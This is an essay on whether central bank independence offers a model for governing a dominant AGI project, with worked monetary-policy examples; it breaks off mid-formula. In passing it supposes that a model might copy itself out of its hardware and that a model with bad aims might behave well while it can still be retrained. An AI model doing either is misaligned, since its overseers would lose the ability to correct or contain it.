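# Where the central bank analogy breaks down for governing a dominant AGI project

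## The comparison between a central bank and an AGI project

A central bank is independent when law and practice protect its policy decisions from instruction or punishment by elected politicians, as they do in some form in most rich democracies. Central bank independence is the best-known case of a democracy handing a powerful technical decision to a board that voters cannot remove, so it comes up in discussions of who should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. If one organisation gets so far ahead in building AGI that no rival can soon match it, somebody will have to decide what it may train, use and release. A board of experts with long terms and a narrow legal mandate is an obvious candidate. How suitable such a board would be depends on how closely these decisions resemble setting interest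 rates.

### What a central bank decides

A central bank manages a country's money. Its main regular decision is where to set the policy interest rate, a short-term rate that influences other borrowing costs. In the United States, the Federal Reserve (the Fed) steers this rate largely by paying interest on reserves, the deposits that commercial banks keep with it. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that wants the Fed to hold fewer assets, counts these payments among the costs of the present system. A bank that can earn 4 per cent at the Fed without risk has little reason to lend overnight for less, so when the Fed pays more, overnight market rates rise. Mortgage and business loan rates tend to rise too. More expensive credit discourages spending, and firms that face weaker demand raise their prices more slowly. A rate cut has the opposite effects.

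Central banks also lend in emergencies to banks or markets that cannot borrow elsewhere, and many of them supervise banks. Independence does not cover all of this work equally. Kohn (2026), a former vice chair of the Fed, told a Bank of Japan conference that the authority Congress has delegated applies mainly to monetary policy. It includes emergency lending to banks but not regulation, which he described as "more inherently political" and which the Fed coordinates with other agencies. This limit matters for AI because approving or forbidding a risky activity looks more like regulation than like setting an interest rate.

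### How the board works

Conti-Brown's *Restoring the Promise of Federal Reserve Governance* traces most of the Fed's design to reforms in 1935, which left it with two governing committees. The Board of Governors has seven members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the policy rate, consists of the seven governors and, in rotation, five of the twelve regional Reserve Bank presidents.

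Several arrangements, called insulation here, protect these officials from outside pressure. Governors serve fourteen-year terms, staggered so that one ends every two years, so a president can count on filling only two of the seven seats in a four-year term. A president can dismiss governors only "for cause", which Kohn says people generally understand to mean serious misconduct, not disagreement over policy. The Fed also controls its own budget. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) points out that the Fed's money comes from interest on the government securities it holds, so Congress cannot cut off its funding in the yearly spending round.

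Accountability, the other half of the design, is the duty to inform a forum, justify decisions to it, and face consequences for them. The committee holds eight scheduled meetings a year and publishes its decision with the members' votes. Kohn dates the immediate announcement of decisions to 1994, under Alan Greenspan, and credits Ben Bernanke with adding regular press conferences. The chair testifies before Congress twice a year. Over the longer run, elected politicians exert control by choosing who fills vacancies. Katz and Miran (2024), in *Reform the Federal Reserve’s Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes*, argue that pure independence is incompatible with democracy, and that every real central bank therefore reflects a series of judgments about how much insulation to trade for how much accountability. That seems right, and it means there is no single "central bank model" for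 an AGI project to copy.

Economists also distinguish between two kinds of independence. A board with goal independence decides what policy should aim for, while a board with instrument independence decides only how to reach an aim set by someone else. The Bank of England has instrument independence, because the finance minister sets the inflation target and the bank's committee sets the interest rate. The Fed has slightly more freedom. Congress has told it to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, but the Fed itself chose to interpret "stable prices" as inflation of 2 per cent a year. It still can't replace the goals set by law with others it thinks would serve the country better, and can only choose how to pursue them.

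Kohn argues that the Fed's independence rests on norms as well as statutes. The most important norm is that officials should not be dismissed over policy disagreements, which he says President Trump has in effect been challenging. A new board that copied the Fed's legal text would therefore start without much of what protects the Fed.

### The decisions of a dominant AGI project

A dominant AGI project is a single organisation, public or private, far enough ahead in building AGI that no rival can soon match it. None exists today, and several companies compete at the frontier. Writers have described different ways one could arise. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed a single international facility with a monopoly on advanced AI development and a moratorium everywhere else. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested a project that major governments would set up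 and many existing efforts would join. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines the case in which the US government takes direct control of development. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes a private version, a publicly traded "AGI Corp" that governments help into the lead through subsidies and rules that deny its competitors advanced chips.

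The legal form matters less here than what the board of such a project would have to decide. Six decisions come up again and again:

1. Starting a large training run. Training is the long computation that turns data into a model. The decision includes what the developers train the model to value and obey.
2. Internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, without public release.
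3. Handing AI research to AI, so that models design and run the experiments that produce their successors.
4. Military or intelligence use.
5. Public release, in which customers use the model through servers that the project controls.
6. Release of the model weights, the file of numbers that is the trained model. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it, copy it or alter it.

All but the first are deployment decisions, which put a system to use or give it more access or authority. Outsiders would normally see only the fifth and sixth. Yet Hastings-Woodhouse argues that catastrophic risks could arise well before release, since a thief could steal the weights of a model in internal use, and a sufficiently capable model might copy itself out of the project's hardware before its training had finished. The sixth can also happen without a board decision. Meta's Llama-1 model, for example,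 leaked onto the internet within days of its debut in 2023 (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023, *The AI power paradox*).

The first decision, which constitution or specification developers align the system to, may carry the most power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that under the most obvious arrangement, the project's governing board would have the final say on that document, including any later changes to it. If so, the board would have goal independence of a kind that no central bank has.

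A central bank's rate committee raises or lowers a single interest rate. The AGI board would face six different kinds of question, and probably no single profession is expert in all of them.

### Boards and agencies already proposed

Hastings-Woodhouse's design is the most detailed. An act of Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts with binding authority over a government project. The board's main powers would be to approve or refuse the training of a large model at a new scale of computing, and the use of an internally deployed model for specified research purposes. These are the first three decisions in the list above.

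The procedure has checkpoints before pre-training (the first and largest phase of training), after pre-training, before internal deployment, and before each grant of further access to systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the technical staff must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. If they cannot make the case, the project stops there. Passing a checkpoint requires a supermajority of the board, while low-risk, reversible matters such as new evaluation methods need only a simple majority. Any worried staff member could halt a training run at once, but longer halts would need approval from progressively more senior people. The president could order a halt alone.

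The board would judge only whether a model is technically safe to train or use, and the wider policy establishment would decide how to use it against rivals. This is close to instrument independence, though Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that there is no clear line between technical and strategic judgments, because fear of a competitor can change how much risk the experts accept.

This design draws on precedents from nuclear governance rather than central banking. The Interim Committee advised the president on atomic policy in 1945. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board makes recommendations that the Department of Energy must answer but can reject, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding decisions.

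Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, proposes something broader and much less detailed. A commission, probably of five members with a chair, would make rules for AI companies, investigate them, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts could review most of this. Sunstein leaves open whether the commission would also license companies. It might have to report on risks within 90 days of its creation, perhaps in classified and unclassified versions. He thinks there is a good argument in principle for making it independent, but he mentions the Fed only as the agency the Supreme Court spared when it recently turned against independent agencies. Such a commission would also regulate a dominant project from outside rather than sit on its board.

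Caputo works at a smaller scale, inside the company, and borrows most directly from the Fed. His example is OpenAI in October 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to pass on to the company's leadership and board. But the leadership appointed the group's members, they rotated every year, and nothing protected them from removal. The board therefore relied for information on people the chief executive controlled. Caputo would protect members of both bodies from removal, have the board ratify their appointments, and give both bodies funding that does not depend on the company's growth. He also explains why such protections work at the Fed. A president in direct control might overstimulate the economy before every election, and a company under pressure for profit is similarly tempted to put short-term gain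 first. Of the three proposals, only Caputo's uses a reason for the Fed's insulation to justify a design for AI.

### Who names central banks as the model

Other writing mostly makes the comparison in passing. Bremmer and Suleyman came closest to a plan when they called for "technoprudential" governance, modelled on the macroprudential policy that protects the financial system as a whole. Their Geotechnology Stability Board would identify dangers from AI and coordinate the response. *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), a one-page version of the proposal from Bremmer's consultancy, Eurasia Group, lists central banks among the institutions to imitate. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) praises financial stability policy for operating largely above normal politics.

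The body they have in mind, however, is the Financial Stability Board, a forum where central bankers, finance ministries and regulators from many countries compare risks and coordinate. It does not set interest rates. GZERO Media's *Making rules for AI before it's too late* blurs this distinction by likening the proposed board to financial authorities handling monetary policy. *What if we had something like the Federal Reserve for AI?* (2023), from the radio programme Marketplace, mainly suggests that central banks react alike in a crisis because they share expertise. AIPolis' *A civic framework for the age of AI*, a minor 2026 platform, borrows from the Federal Reserve more literally. Its Federal AI Safety Commission would have seven members, fourteen-year terms, protection from removal and its own funding, "one step beyond Federal Reserve independence".

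Policymakers in Washington have recently been looking at a different financial body, FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) examines proposals modelled on it. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give the central choice, the pace of development, to a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments rather than to an expert board.

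### When a lesson carries over

By analogy, a device that works in one case should also work in a second if the second shares the feature that makes it work. If that feature is missing, the argument fails, however much else the two cases have in common. Differences unrelated to why the device works can be ignored, such as the fact that a central bank handles money and an AGI project handles software.

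Bremmer and Suleyman apply this test to the nuclear comparison. Arms control relied on weapons being hard to build and held by governments. AI models are easy to copy and held by private companies, so Bremmer and Suleyman doubt that the old treaties are a sufficient guide. They still want to borrow verification methods for chips and data centres, which are physical and scarce. The Council on Foreign Relations applies a similar test to the FINRA model and observes that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset.

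Only part of the lesson from the Fed's budget applies to an AGI project. An AGI oversight board should not depend for money on the people it must be able to refuse, because that dependence would frighten it into agreement. But it could not copy the Fed's solution. The Fed is funded by interest on securities that it buys with money it creates, and an AGI board would have no such income. Congress could endow the board, or the industry could fund it, an option Sunstein raises without settling. Industry funding has its own risks, and the Council on Foreign Relations compares it to the fees that credit-rating agencies collected from the issuers they rated before the 2008 crisis.

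If the analogy fails for a device, the Fed's success is no evidence for that device, but the device could still be a good one. Removal protection for an AGI board, for example, might still be wise for reasons drawn from nuclear regulation. The table pairs the features of monetary policy that matter most to the analogy with the devices that depend on them.

| Feature of monetary policy | Governance device that relies on it |
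|---|---|
| Politicians gain in the short run from rates that are too low | Removal protection and a separate budget |
| The committee decides again every few weeks | Long, staggered terms, with reappointment and reputation resting on a record |
| The committee can undo most mistakes at a later meeting | Wide discretion by simple majority, with review afterwards |
| Official statistics measure inflation and employment | A mandate in law against which outsiders can judge results |
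| The committee can publish its decisions and reasons | Recorded votes, testimony and outside criticism |
| Rate decisions seldom involve military secrets or command | Distance from the president and the security agencies |
| The legislature keeps the practical power to change the law | Delegation to an unelected board in the first place |

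## Why interest rates are delegated, and whether those reasons apply to AGI

The economic case for an independent central bank starts from the problem that a government may sincerely promise low inflation because that is the best policy in advance, then find that breaking the promise is better once people have acted on it. Economists call this time inconsistency. An AGI project has the same problem only if somebody acts on its promises in the same way.

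### Why governments break good promises

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses the example of a flood plain to explain the problem. Ideally nobody would build houses there, and nobody would if the government could bind itself never to build dams. But people know the government will protect the houses once they exist, so they build them, and the government pays for the dams. Patent policy poses a similar problem. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, but inventors will not bother to invent if they expect this.

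Kydland and Prescott stress that even a policymaker who weighs the whole future correctly gets the worse result in these examples, because nothing makes later policymakers consider how expectations of their policies affect people's earlier decisions. The problem disappears if people's earlier decisions do not depend on the policy they expect, or if those decisions make no difference to society.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, applied this reasoning to inflation. They wrote society's loss in any one period as

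L = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages and prices. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of inflation being higher than people expected, which lowers unemployment for a while and shrinks the government's debts in real terms. Barro and Gordon estimated that in 1981, when US public debt was about $1 trillion, one percentage point of surprise inflation cut the real value of that debt by about $10 billion. a and b are the weights society puts on the harm and the benefit.

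Take a = 1 and b = 4, with inflation in percentage points. People form their expectations before the government acts. Each further point of inflation then brings a benefit of 4 and a harm that rises with π, and the two balance at π = b/a, or 4 per cent. If people had expected zero, 4 per cent would surprise them and the loss would be 8 − 16 = −8, a net gain. But people understand the government's incentives and expect 4 per cent, so unemployment does not fall and society bears a loss of 8. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, the loss would be 0. Concern for its reputation in later periods may lead a government to choose lower inflation, but this motive is absent when there is only one period.

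### An agent who dislikes inflation more

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed delegating the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. Suppose this agent's a is 4, while society's is still 1. The agent chooses inflation of b/a = 1 per cent. People know the agent's views and expect 1 per cent, so society's loss is ½ × 1² = 0.5, compared with 8 when the government decides.

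The economic argument for choosing an agent with different preferences holds even if the agent has no reputation and makes only one decision, because the improvement comes entirely from what the agent wants in that period. Much of central bank governance does depend on repetition, but the fact that AGI decisions may come only once is not enough reason to dismiss the analogy.

In the example, an agent with an even higher a would do better still, and one who refused all inflation would bring the loss down to 0. Rogoff showed that this no longer holds when shocks hit the economy. The ideal agent then puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation, because an agent who cares about nothing else will not respond when unemployment jumps. To see this in the example, suppose b is 2 in calm years and 6 after a bad shock, with equal chances, and only the agent learns which it is in time to act. An agent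 who refuses all inflation still brings the loss to 0. An agent with a = 5 allows 0.4 per cent inflation in calm years and 1.2 per cent after a shock. People expect 0.8 per cent, and society's average loss is −0.4, which is lower than 0 and the lowest any agent of this kind can achieve.

Rogoff's *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (2021) describes a general trade-off between credibility and flexibility. Milton Friedman wanted to write a fixed growth rate for the money supply into the US constitution. Rogoff thinks this would have been a mistake, because Friedman did not foresee how changes in payment systems would upset the demand for money. An AGI charter that permanently capped the computing power used for training would have the same weakness. If developers found much more efficient methods, they could train a dangerous model without exceeding the cap.

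### Can the government simply take the power back?

Bennett McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that a contract between a government and its central bank only relocates the commitment problem. A government that cannot keep its promise about inflation has the same reason to break its promise to leave the central bank alone. McCallum also denied that a central bank with discretion will necessarily inflate, since it can choose not to.

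In the example, people expect 1 per cent from the agent. If the government takes back control and chooses 4 per cent, the loss falls from 0.5 to 8 − 12 = −4, a gain of 4.5. Delegation works here only if the legal trouble and public anger from overriding the agent would outweigh this gain for the government. Otherwise the government will override the agent, people will see this coming and expect 4 per cent, and society will be back at a loss of at least 8.

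Rogoff recalls that referees made much the same complaint about his 1985 paper, calling an independent central bank "merely a superficial veil" that the government could strip away whenever convenient. He answered that the institution creates frictions, which may be enough. Later theorists disagreed about how much frictions achieve. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, found that delegation does not solve the problem if the government can replace the banker freely, and that adding a replacement cost improves poor outcomes but makes the best policy less credible. But Driffill and Rotondi, in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, found that in their model, delegation with suitable replacement costs lets more economies sustain zero inflation than could without it.

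Events since the 1980s give Rogoff some support. He notes that 45 countries had inflation above 40 per cent as recently as 1992, and that inflation fell across the world as one country after another made its central bank independent. He attributes some of the fall to cheap Chinese imports and computers, but argues that its timing in different countries points mainly to independence. The timing can't fully settle the matter, because a country whose voters are tired of inflation is also more likely to create an independent central bank.

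McCallum's objection is much more serious for a dominant AGI project. A government that overrides its central bank gains perhaps a year or two of lower unemployment, whereas seizing control of a dominant AGI project might give it a lasting military and economic advantage over every other country and over its opponents at home. Frictions large enough to deter a government from overriding its central bank may therefore be far too small to deter it from seizing the project.

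### Who acts on an AGI project's promises

Kydland and Prescott describe economic planning as a game against people who form expectations, rather than "a game against nature". The central safety question for an AGI project looks much more like a game against nature. Whether a new model would escape its developers' control or help somebody build a weapon does not depend on what the public expected the board to decide. A board could still be too hasty, but not because of time inconsistency.

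The credibility problem does arise when others give something up because they trust the project. Suppose several governments agree to close their own AGI programmes and join a single one, as some proposals for an international project envisage. The host country promises to share the benefits and never to use the system against its partners. Once the partners have dismantled their programmes, the host has much less to lose by breaking that promise. The partners can foresee this, so they may refuse to join or may secretly keep a programme running. Like the public's expectation of 4 per cent inflation, their distrust leaves everyone worse off even before anyone breaks a promise.

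Rogoff's remedy would be to give the relevant decisions to people who care more about the partners than the host government does, such as board members the partners appoint. This might help, but the host's police and army could still enter the data centres, so McCallum's objection applies here too.

Investors face a similar risk. Barro and Gordon compare surprise inflation to an unexpected tax on existing capital. In the privately owned "AGI Corp" that Bostrom describes, shareholders would pay for the data centres first and hope to collect profits later, and a government would be most tempted to confiscate those profits once the money was spent. A board that the government could not command would reassure investors and so help the project raise money, but that is hardly a reason for the public to trust the board with safety.

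The flood plain example also applies fairly directly to AGI. If hospitals, banks and ministries expect that the board will never withdraw a model they rely on, they have little reason to maintain a fallback. When a serious fault appears, withdrawing the model would do so much damage that the board leaves it running. An independent board solves this only if it is willing to shut down a system that hospitals are using, and it isn't obvious that experts would be more willing than politicians. Kydland and Prescott's remedy for the flood plain was a law against building houses there. For AGI, that would mean limiting in advance how much essential services can depend on any one model.

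### Is there a known bias towards haste?

Central bankers usually defend independence with a simpler argument about impatience. In *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), Blinder drew on his time as vice chairman of the Fed to give three reasons for independence. Monetary policy is somewhat technical, so trained specialists can probably do it better than amateurs, though he considers this the least important reason. The effects of monetary policy take a long time to appear, so it requires patience. And fighting inflation raises unemployment well before it brings benefits, so politicians facing an election would inflate too much.

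In *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, McCallum (2010) bases the case for central bank independence on timing alone. When a central bank eases policy, output and employment start to rise within two or three months, but inflation picks up only after one or two years. More impatient policymakers will therefore accept more inflation. McCallum says economists of every school agree that this delay exists, although they disagree about its exact cause.

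This argument applies to AGI more easily than time inconsistency does, because it doesn't depend on anyone forming expectations. Deploying a powerful model could bring revenue or a military advantage within months, while the harm might come later or fall on people with no say in the decision. Caputo's proposal for company safety teams rests on the same reasoning.

The evidence that a dominant AGI project would be too hasty is much thinner, however. Economists know about the inflationary bias from decades of experience in many countries. Kohn mentions the pressure that Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon put on their Fed chairs, and observes that inflation has often followed when central banks gave way. Nobody has ever run a dominant AGI project, so the claim that it would be too hasty is an inference from incentives, and some of those incentives favor caution. Companies in a close race can say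 that a rival will go ahead if they don't. A project that no rival can soon match has lost most of that excuse. It may still hurry because it fears losing its lead, or because delay would do real harm if the technology could cure diseases.

The Fed's design protects its officials from elected politicians because politicians are the main source of pressure for low interest rates. In an AGI project, pressure to move fast could come from managers, investors or security agencies, while voters might prefer to go slower. Copying the Fed's protections would then shield a board overseeing the project from the people most likely to back it when it refuses something. The board would need protection from the project itself before protection from the legislature.

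### Do the experts share the bias?

Rogoff's remedy depends on finding an agent with known policy leanings, which central banks can do reasonably well. McCallum describes regional Reserve Bank presidents as generally more hawkish on inflation than the governors in Washington, and a candidate's speeches and votes usually show his or her views.

Choosing people for an AGI board would be harder. Many of those who best understand the most advanced models have spent their careers building them, and some own shares in the companies that do. They may be as eager to proceed as the project's managers. Researchers who specialise in AI safety may lean towards caution, but they have no record of comparable decisions that would show a government how cautious they are. Rogoff's result about finite weights applies here too, because a member who would refuse every model, however small the risk, would protect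 the public from accidents but deny it everything useful that AGI might do.

Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), offer a different reason to trust experts, which does not require them to have unusual preferences. In their model, a policy's result is the sum of the policymaker's ability, effort and luck, but voters and employers see only the result. An elected politician wants to clear the threshold for re-election and gains nothing by going beyond it, while an appointed official wants to look as able as possible to future employers and professional peers, and so benefits from any improvement in the result.

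This difference matters most when people are very unsure how able the policymaker is. If winning office and a reputation for talent are each valued at 1, and ability and luck each have a variance of 1, the reward for a little extra effort is 0.5 for the official and about 0.28 for the politician. If the variance of ability rises to 4, the official's reward rises to 0.8, because results are much better evidence of talent. The politician's falls to about 0.18, because the election depends more on talent and less on effort. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that difficult technical tasks, where ability varies widely, suit appointed officials.

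Judging whether a new AI system is dangerous seems to be such a task. But in Alesina and Tabellini's model, officials work hard to impress their professional peers, so what those peers admire matters a great deal. Central bankers earn respect from other economists for keeping inflation low. If AI researchers mainly respect people who build more capable systems, an expert who hopes to return to the field has a reason to approve the next one. Safety is also hard to measure, but in the model, more luck in the results weakens the incentives of politicians and officials alike, so this difficulty is not in itself an argument for either.

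### Preferences, instruments and values

While defending the Fed, Blinder noticed that his reasons also applied to taxation. Tax policy is technical, its effects take years, and its harms tend to come before its benefits. Yet Congress sets taxes itself. He concluded that the country might delegate more, and sketched an independent tax authority. Congress would decide what to tax and how to treat rich and poor, and the authority would work out the details.

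Blinder would decide whether to delegate a policy by how much it depends on expertise rather than values, how long a horizon it needs, and whether it affects most citizens similarly or only particular groups. He admitted that the last criterion creates a dilemma. Lobbying does the most damage when a policy creates winners and losers, which is a reason to delegate it, but deciding who should win is a value judgment, which is a reason not to. *Unheard Nerds*, a review of his later work, quotes a firmer version of the test, that an issue is unsuitable for experts if value judgments are central to it.

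Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set stricter conditions in *Unelected Power* (2018). He argued that an independent agency should take over a policy only if legislators can specify the goal, the public's preferences about it are reasonably settled, and the government has trouble committing to it. There must also be good reason to expect the agency's instruments to work, and the agency must not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values. Price stability comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Most people dislike inflation, and central banks have long experience of reducing it by raising interest rates.

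Public preferences about AGI are not settled in this way. Nearly everybody wants to avoid a catastrophe, but a board cannot infer from that whether to accept a 1 per cent risk of one in exchange for faster medical progress. Blinder notes that even members of the Fed's rate committee who agree on every forecast can vote differently, because they weigh unemployment and inflation differently. Congress has at least narrowed their choice to two goals, neither of which involves risking everybody's life. This is one reason proposals such as Landemore's let citizens decide the pace of development.

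A board can be fairly confident about the effect of refusing a training run, but much less confident about the effect of approving one. Stopping a run reliably prevents whatever it would have produced, at least while no rival is close behind. Nobody has a comparably reliable way to make a powerful model safe to use.

Most of the six decisions that such a board would face involve choices about distribution and values. Public release creates winners and losers in the labour market. Military use determines which countries have something to fear. The specification that developers train the model to follow determines whose values the model promotes. In Alesina and Tabellini's example, a politician dividing benefits among three voters gives half to each of two and nothing to the third. An official with instructions to divide equally does better. They cite India, where an independent Finance Commission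 distributed revenue among the states more in line with need than a partly political commission did. But if nobody can write down what a fair division is, the official's choice is arbitrary, and voters who dislike risk are better off with the politician.

AGI is in that position because there is no agreed formula for sharing its benefits or choosing its values, and without one a legislature can't give the board usable instructions. Alesina and Tabellini's companion paper adds that politicians do better where policies interact and losers need compensation, while officials do better where vested interests have large stakes. Both conditions apply to AGI. A legislature would want experts who could resist the companies, but it would not want them to decide how to compensate displaced workers.

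Delegation comes closest to meeting Tucker's and Blinder's conditions when a legislature asks the board a much narrower question, such as how likely a particular model is to cause a catastrophe and whether that likelihood exceeds a limit set in law. Even this question is not purely technical, as Hastings-Woodhouse conceded about the boundary between safety and strategy. But answering it is recognisably a job for specialists, unlike choosing the model's values or its military targets.

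### The critics of independent central banks

Some critics think that central banks fail these tests too. *Bank on Democracy*, an essay written in reply to Blinder, draws the opposite conclusion from his comparison with taxation. It argues that short-term thinking and special interests distort policy in many areas, from welfare to foreign affairs, yet democracies leave those areas to elected politicians. If monetary policy is not distinctive, it deserves no special treatment. Anyone who accepts this argument is unlikely to want to extend the central bank model to AGI.

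Morris (2025), in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*, applies Tucker's conditions and finds that central banks violate his condition about distribution. Higher interest rates reduce inflation by restraining wages and costing some people their jobs, so in her view they move wealth from workers to owners of capital. She would not abolish the central bank's autonomy, but she would keep the Australian government's power to override it, and add a job guarantee and compulsory savings so that controlling inflation requires less unemployment. She also suggests asking whom an insulated institution protects, because a bill of rights takes power from the majority to protect vulnerable minorities, while on her account an independent central bank can protect people who are already powerful.

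Palley (2019), in *Central Bank Independence*, goes further and calls the debate rigged. He argues that independence is a product of neoliberal economics, that it builds the interests behind that school into government, and that it fails even by the school's own logic. Debelle and Fischer (1994) were more moderate, finding that the research did not establish that more independence is always better. Germany's Bundesbank, then the usual model of an independent central bank, had caused two big recessions since 1980 in keeping prices stable, even though its great credibility should have let it keep inflation low with less harm to the economy.

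Katz and Miran object from the other side of politics. They accept that monetary policy needs protection from short-term pressure, but blame the Fed's governance for groupthink and for its slow response to inflation in 2021. They complain that officials can lose their jobs over improper personal trading but not over ruinous policy errors. They share many of Tucker's concerns, but doubt that politicians and central bankers will soon agree to keep to narrow mandates. Kohn, who defends independence, also thinks the Fed's 2020 framework delayed its response to inflation and stretched a narrow mandate by invoking the job prospects of disadvantaged groups.

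All these complaints would be more serious in an AGI project. If a change in interest rates shifts too much wealth for an unelected committee to decide, the release of a system that could do most people's jobs certainly does. Groupthink is a particular danger in a dominant project because few outside experts may have seen its models. Morris's question about whom the institution protects is also worth asking of any proposed board. Insulation protects the public when it lets board members refuse a profitable but dangerous training run, but it mainly protects the members and whoever appointed them when it lets them choose the model's values without interference.

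Most of the critics, though, object to how much power central banks have and how little they answer for it. Morris still wants a central bank with some autonomy, and Katz and Miran want one free from daily politics. Their arguments give no reason to believe a legislature could assess a model's dangers alone or would reliably look beyond the next election. The need for expertise and long-term thinking still justifies some insulation from politics for an AGI board, even where time inconsistency does not.

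Blinder describes an arrangement that would keep this insulation narrow. When Congress could not agree which military bases to close, it had a nonpartisan commission draw up a list, then held a single vote on the whole list. A similar rule could be combined with Hastings-Woodhouse's split between judging safety and deciding use. Elected officials could decline to use a model that the board had cleared, but could not approve one that it had refused. If the main danger is haste, the board needs only the power to refuse. The board could still refuse too often, and the legislature would have to watch for that when choosing board members.

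## Repeated decisions and decisions made once

The Fed's rate committee answers much the same question eight times a year, so its members have a reputation to protect, outsiders have a record to judge them by, and the institution can learn from its failures. Most AGI decisions are also made more than once, but a board that decided only once whether a dominant AGI project may use its system would have none of these advantages.

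### What a reputation is worth

In the one-period model, if people trust the government to deliver zero inflation, it gains by surprising them with 4 per cent. Barro and Gordon then extend the model to repeated periods. If inflation matches what people expected, they believe the government's announcement for the next period. If it surprises them, they expect 4 per cent in the next period, and the government can then do no better than deliver it. After one such period, they trust the government again.

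The government therefore weighs a gain today against a loss tomorrow. Let d be the weight it puts on the next period, multiplied by the chance that the government will still be there. If it values the next period at 90 per cent of the present one and is certain to be there, d is 0.9. If it has only an even chance of being there, d is 0.45.

With a = 1 and b = 4, as before, a government that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 8 in the current period. The loss of trust makes the next period worse by 8, which counts for only 8d today. Because d is below 1, the government always gains by breaking the promise, so people have no reason to believe it.

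A promise of low but positive inflation can be credible, because the government has less to gain by breaking it. If the promised rate is π\*, the gain from cheating is (a/2)(b/a − π\*)², and the cost in the next period is d(a/2)[(b/a)² − π\*²]. At the lowest rate people can believe, the two are equal. Dividing both by (a/2)(b/a − π\*) gives b/a − π\* = d(b/a + π\*), and therefore

π\* = (b/a)(1 − d)/(1 + d)

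With b/a = 4, this best enforceable rate is about 0.2 per cent when d is 0.9, 1.5 per cent when d is 0.45, and 4 per cent, as in the one-period model, when d is 0. Barro and Gordon expect d to fall in wartime, and inflation to rise as a result. They also find that a government benefits from being stricter in calm periods than it would like, because the trust it earns is most valuable in an emergency.

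These numbers depend on how long people punish the government for breaking its word. If the punishment never ended, zero inflation would be credible whenever d was at least 0.5. Barro and Gordon admit that they have no satisfactory way to say which punishment people would settle on. *A Generic Model of Monetary Policy, Inflation, and Reputation* also finds that whether reputation can substitute for a binding commitment depends critically on the public's memory and the ruler's prospects of survival. Some economists went further and concluded that reputation made legal limits on money growth unnecessary. Rogoff (1986) set out to test that conclusion against a range of models in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*.

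An AGI project can have a reputation in this sense only with people who can respond to what it does. Suppose the host country promises its partners a share of the benefits if they close their own programmes. While the partners can still restart those programmes or withhold chips, the host needs their cooperation next year, so its d is high. As its lead grows, it needs them less, and its d falls towards zero while the gain from breaking the promise increases. The partners should therefore expect reputation to protect them early on but not later.

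### A last round that everybody can see

Barro and Gordon's bargain also collapses if everybody knows when the game will end. Suppose it ends after period 20. In that period the government has no future trust to lose, so it chooses 4 per cent, and people expect 4 per cent whatever happened in period 19. Cheating in period 19 therefore doesn't change what people expect in period 20, so the government cheats in period 19 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

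If every partner knew that a particular training run would give the host a permanent lead, cooperation before that run would unravel in the same way. But nobody is likely to know which run that is. A host that sees an even chance that the next run will give it a permanent lead has a d of about 0.45 rather than 0, which is enough to support some restraint.

Backus and Driffill (1985), in *Inflation and Reputation*, found another way the bargain can hold, even when the last period is known. In their model, people do not know what kind of government they face. Barro (1986), in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, analyzed a similar case with the loss function used here. One kind of official is committed to zero inflation, while the other is free to inflate but imitates the first for as long as low inflation expectations are worth having.

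Suppose an official serves for 20 periods and cares equally about all of them, and the public initially believes there is a one in eight chance that the official is bound. Barro's formulas then imply that an official who is not bound will keep inflation at zero for the first 17 periods. The official may cheat in periods 18 and 19, and will certainly cheat in period 20 if the public still has not found out. According to Driffill's summary of the result in *Macroeconomic Policy Games with Incomplete Information*, doubt about the government can keep inflation at zero for most of the game without any formal commitment.

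For 17 periods the two kinds of official behave identically, so the public learns nothing about which one it has. In the last three periods people expect 2 per cent inflation, and an official who is bound to zero inflation causes unemployment by delivering it, without lowering expectations. Barro calls the results discouraging for anyone who hopes reputation will lower expected inflation.

An AGI project could likewise keep every promise for years because it would gain little by breaking them. Its partners would benefit, but they would be wrong to treat this record as evidence of how the project will behave with a decisive lead. Similarly, a capable model with bad aims has a reason to behave well while its developers can still retrain it.

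### How many decisions make a track record

Even without anyone pretending, it takes a surprisingly long time to find out whether a committee is any good. Suppose its members are right 60 per cent of the time, and an observer wants to tell them from people who toss a coin. The observer accepts a 5 per cent risk of mistaking a coin-tosser for an expert, and wants an 80 per cent chance of recognising a real expert. The number of decisions this takes is roughly

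n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49)/0.1]² ≈ 150

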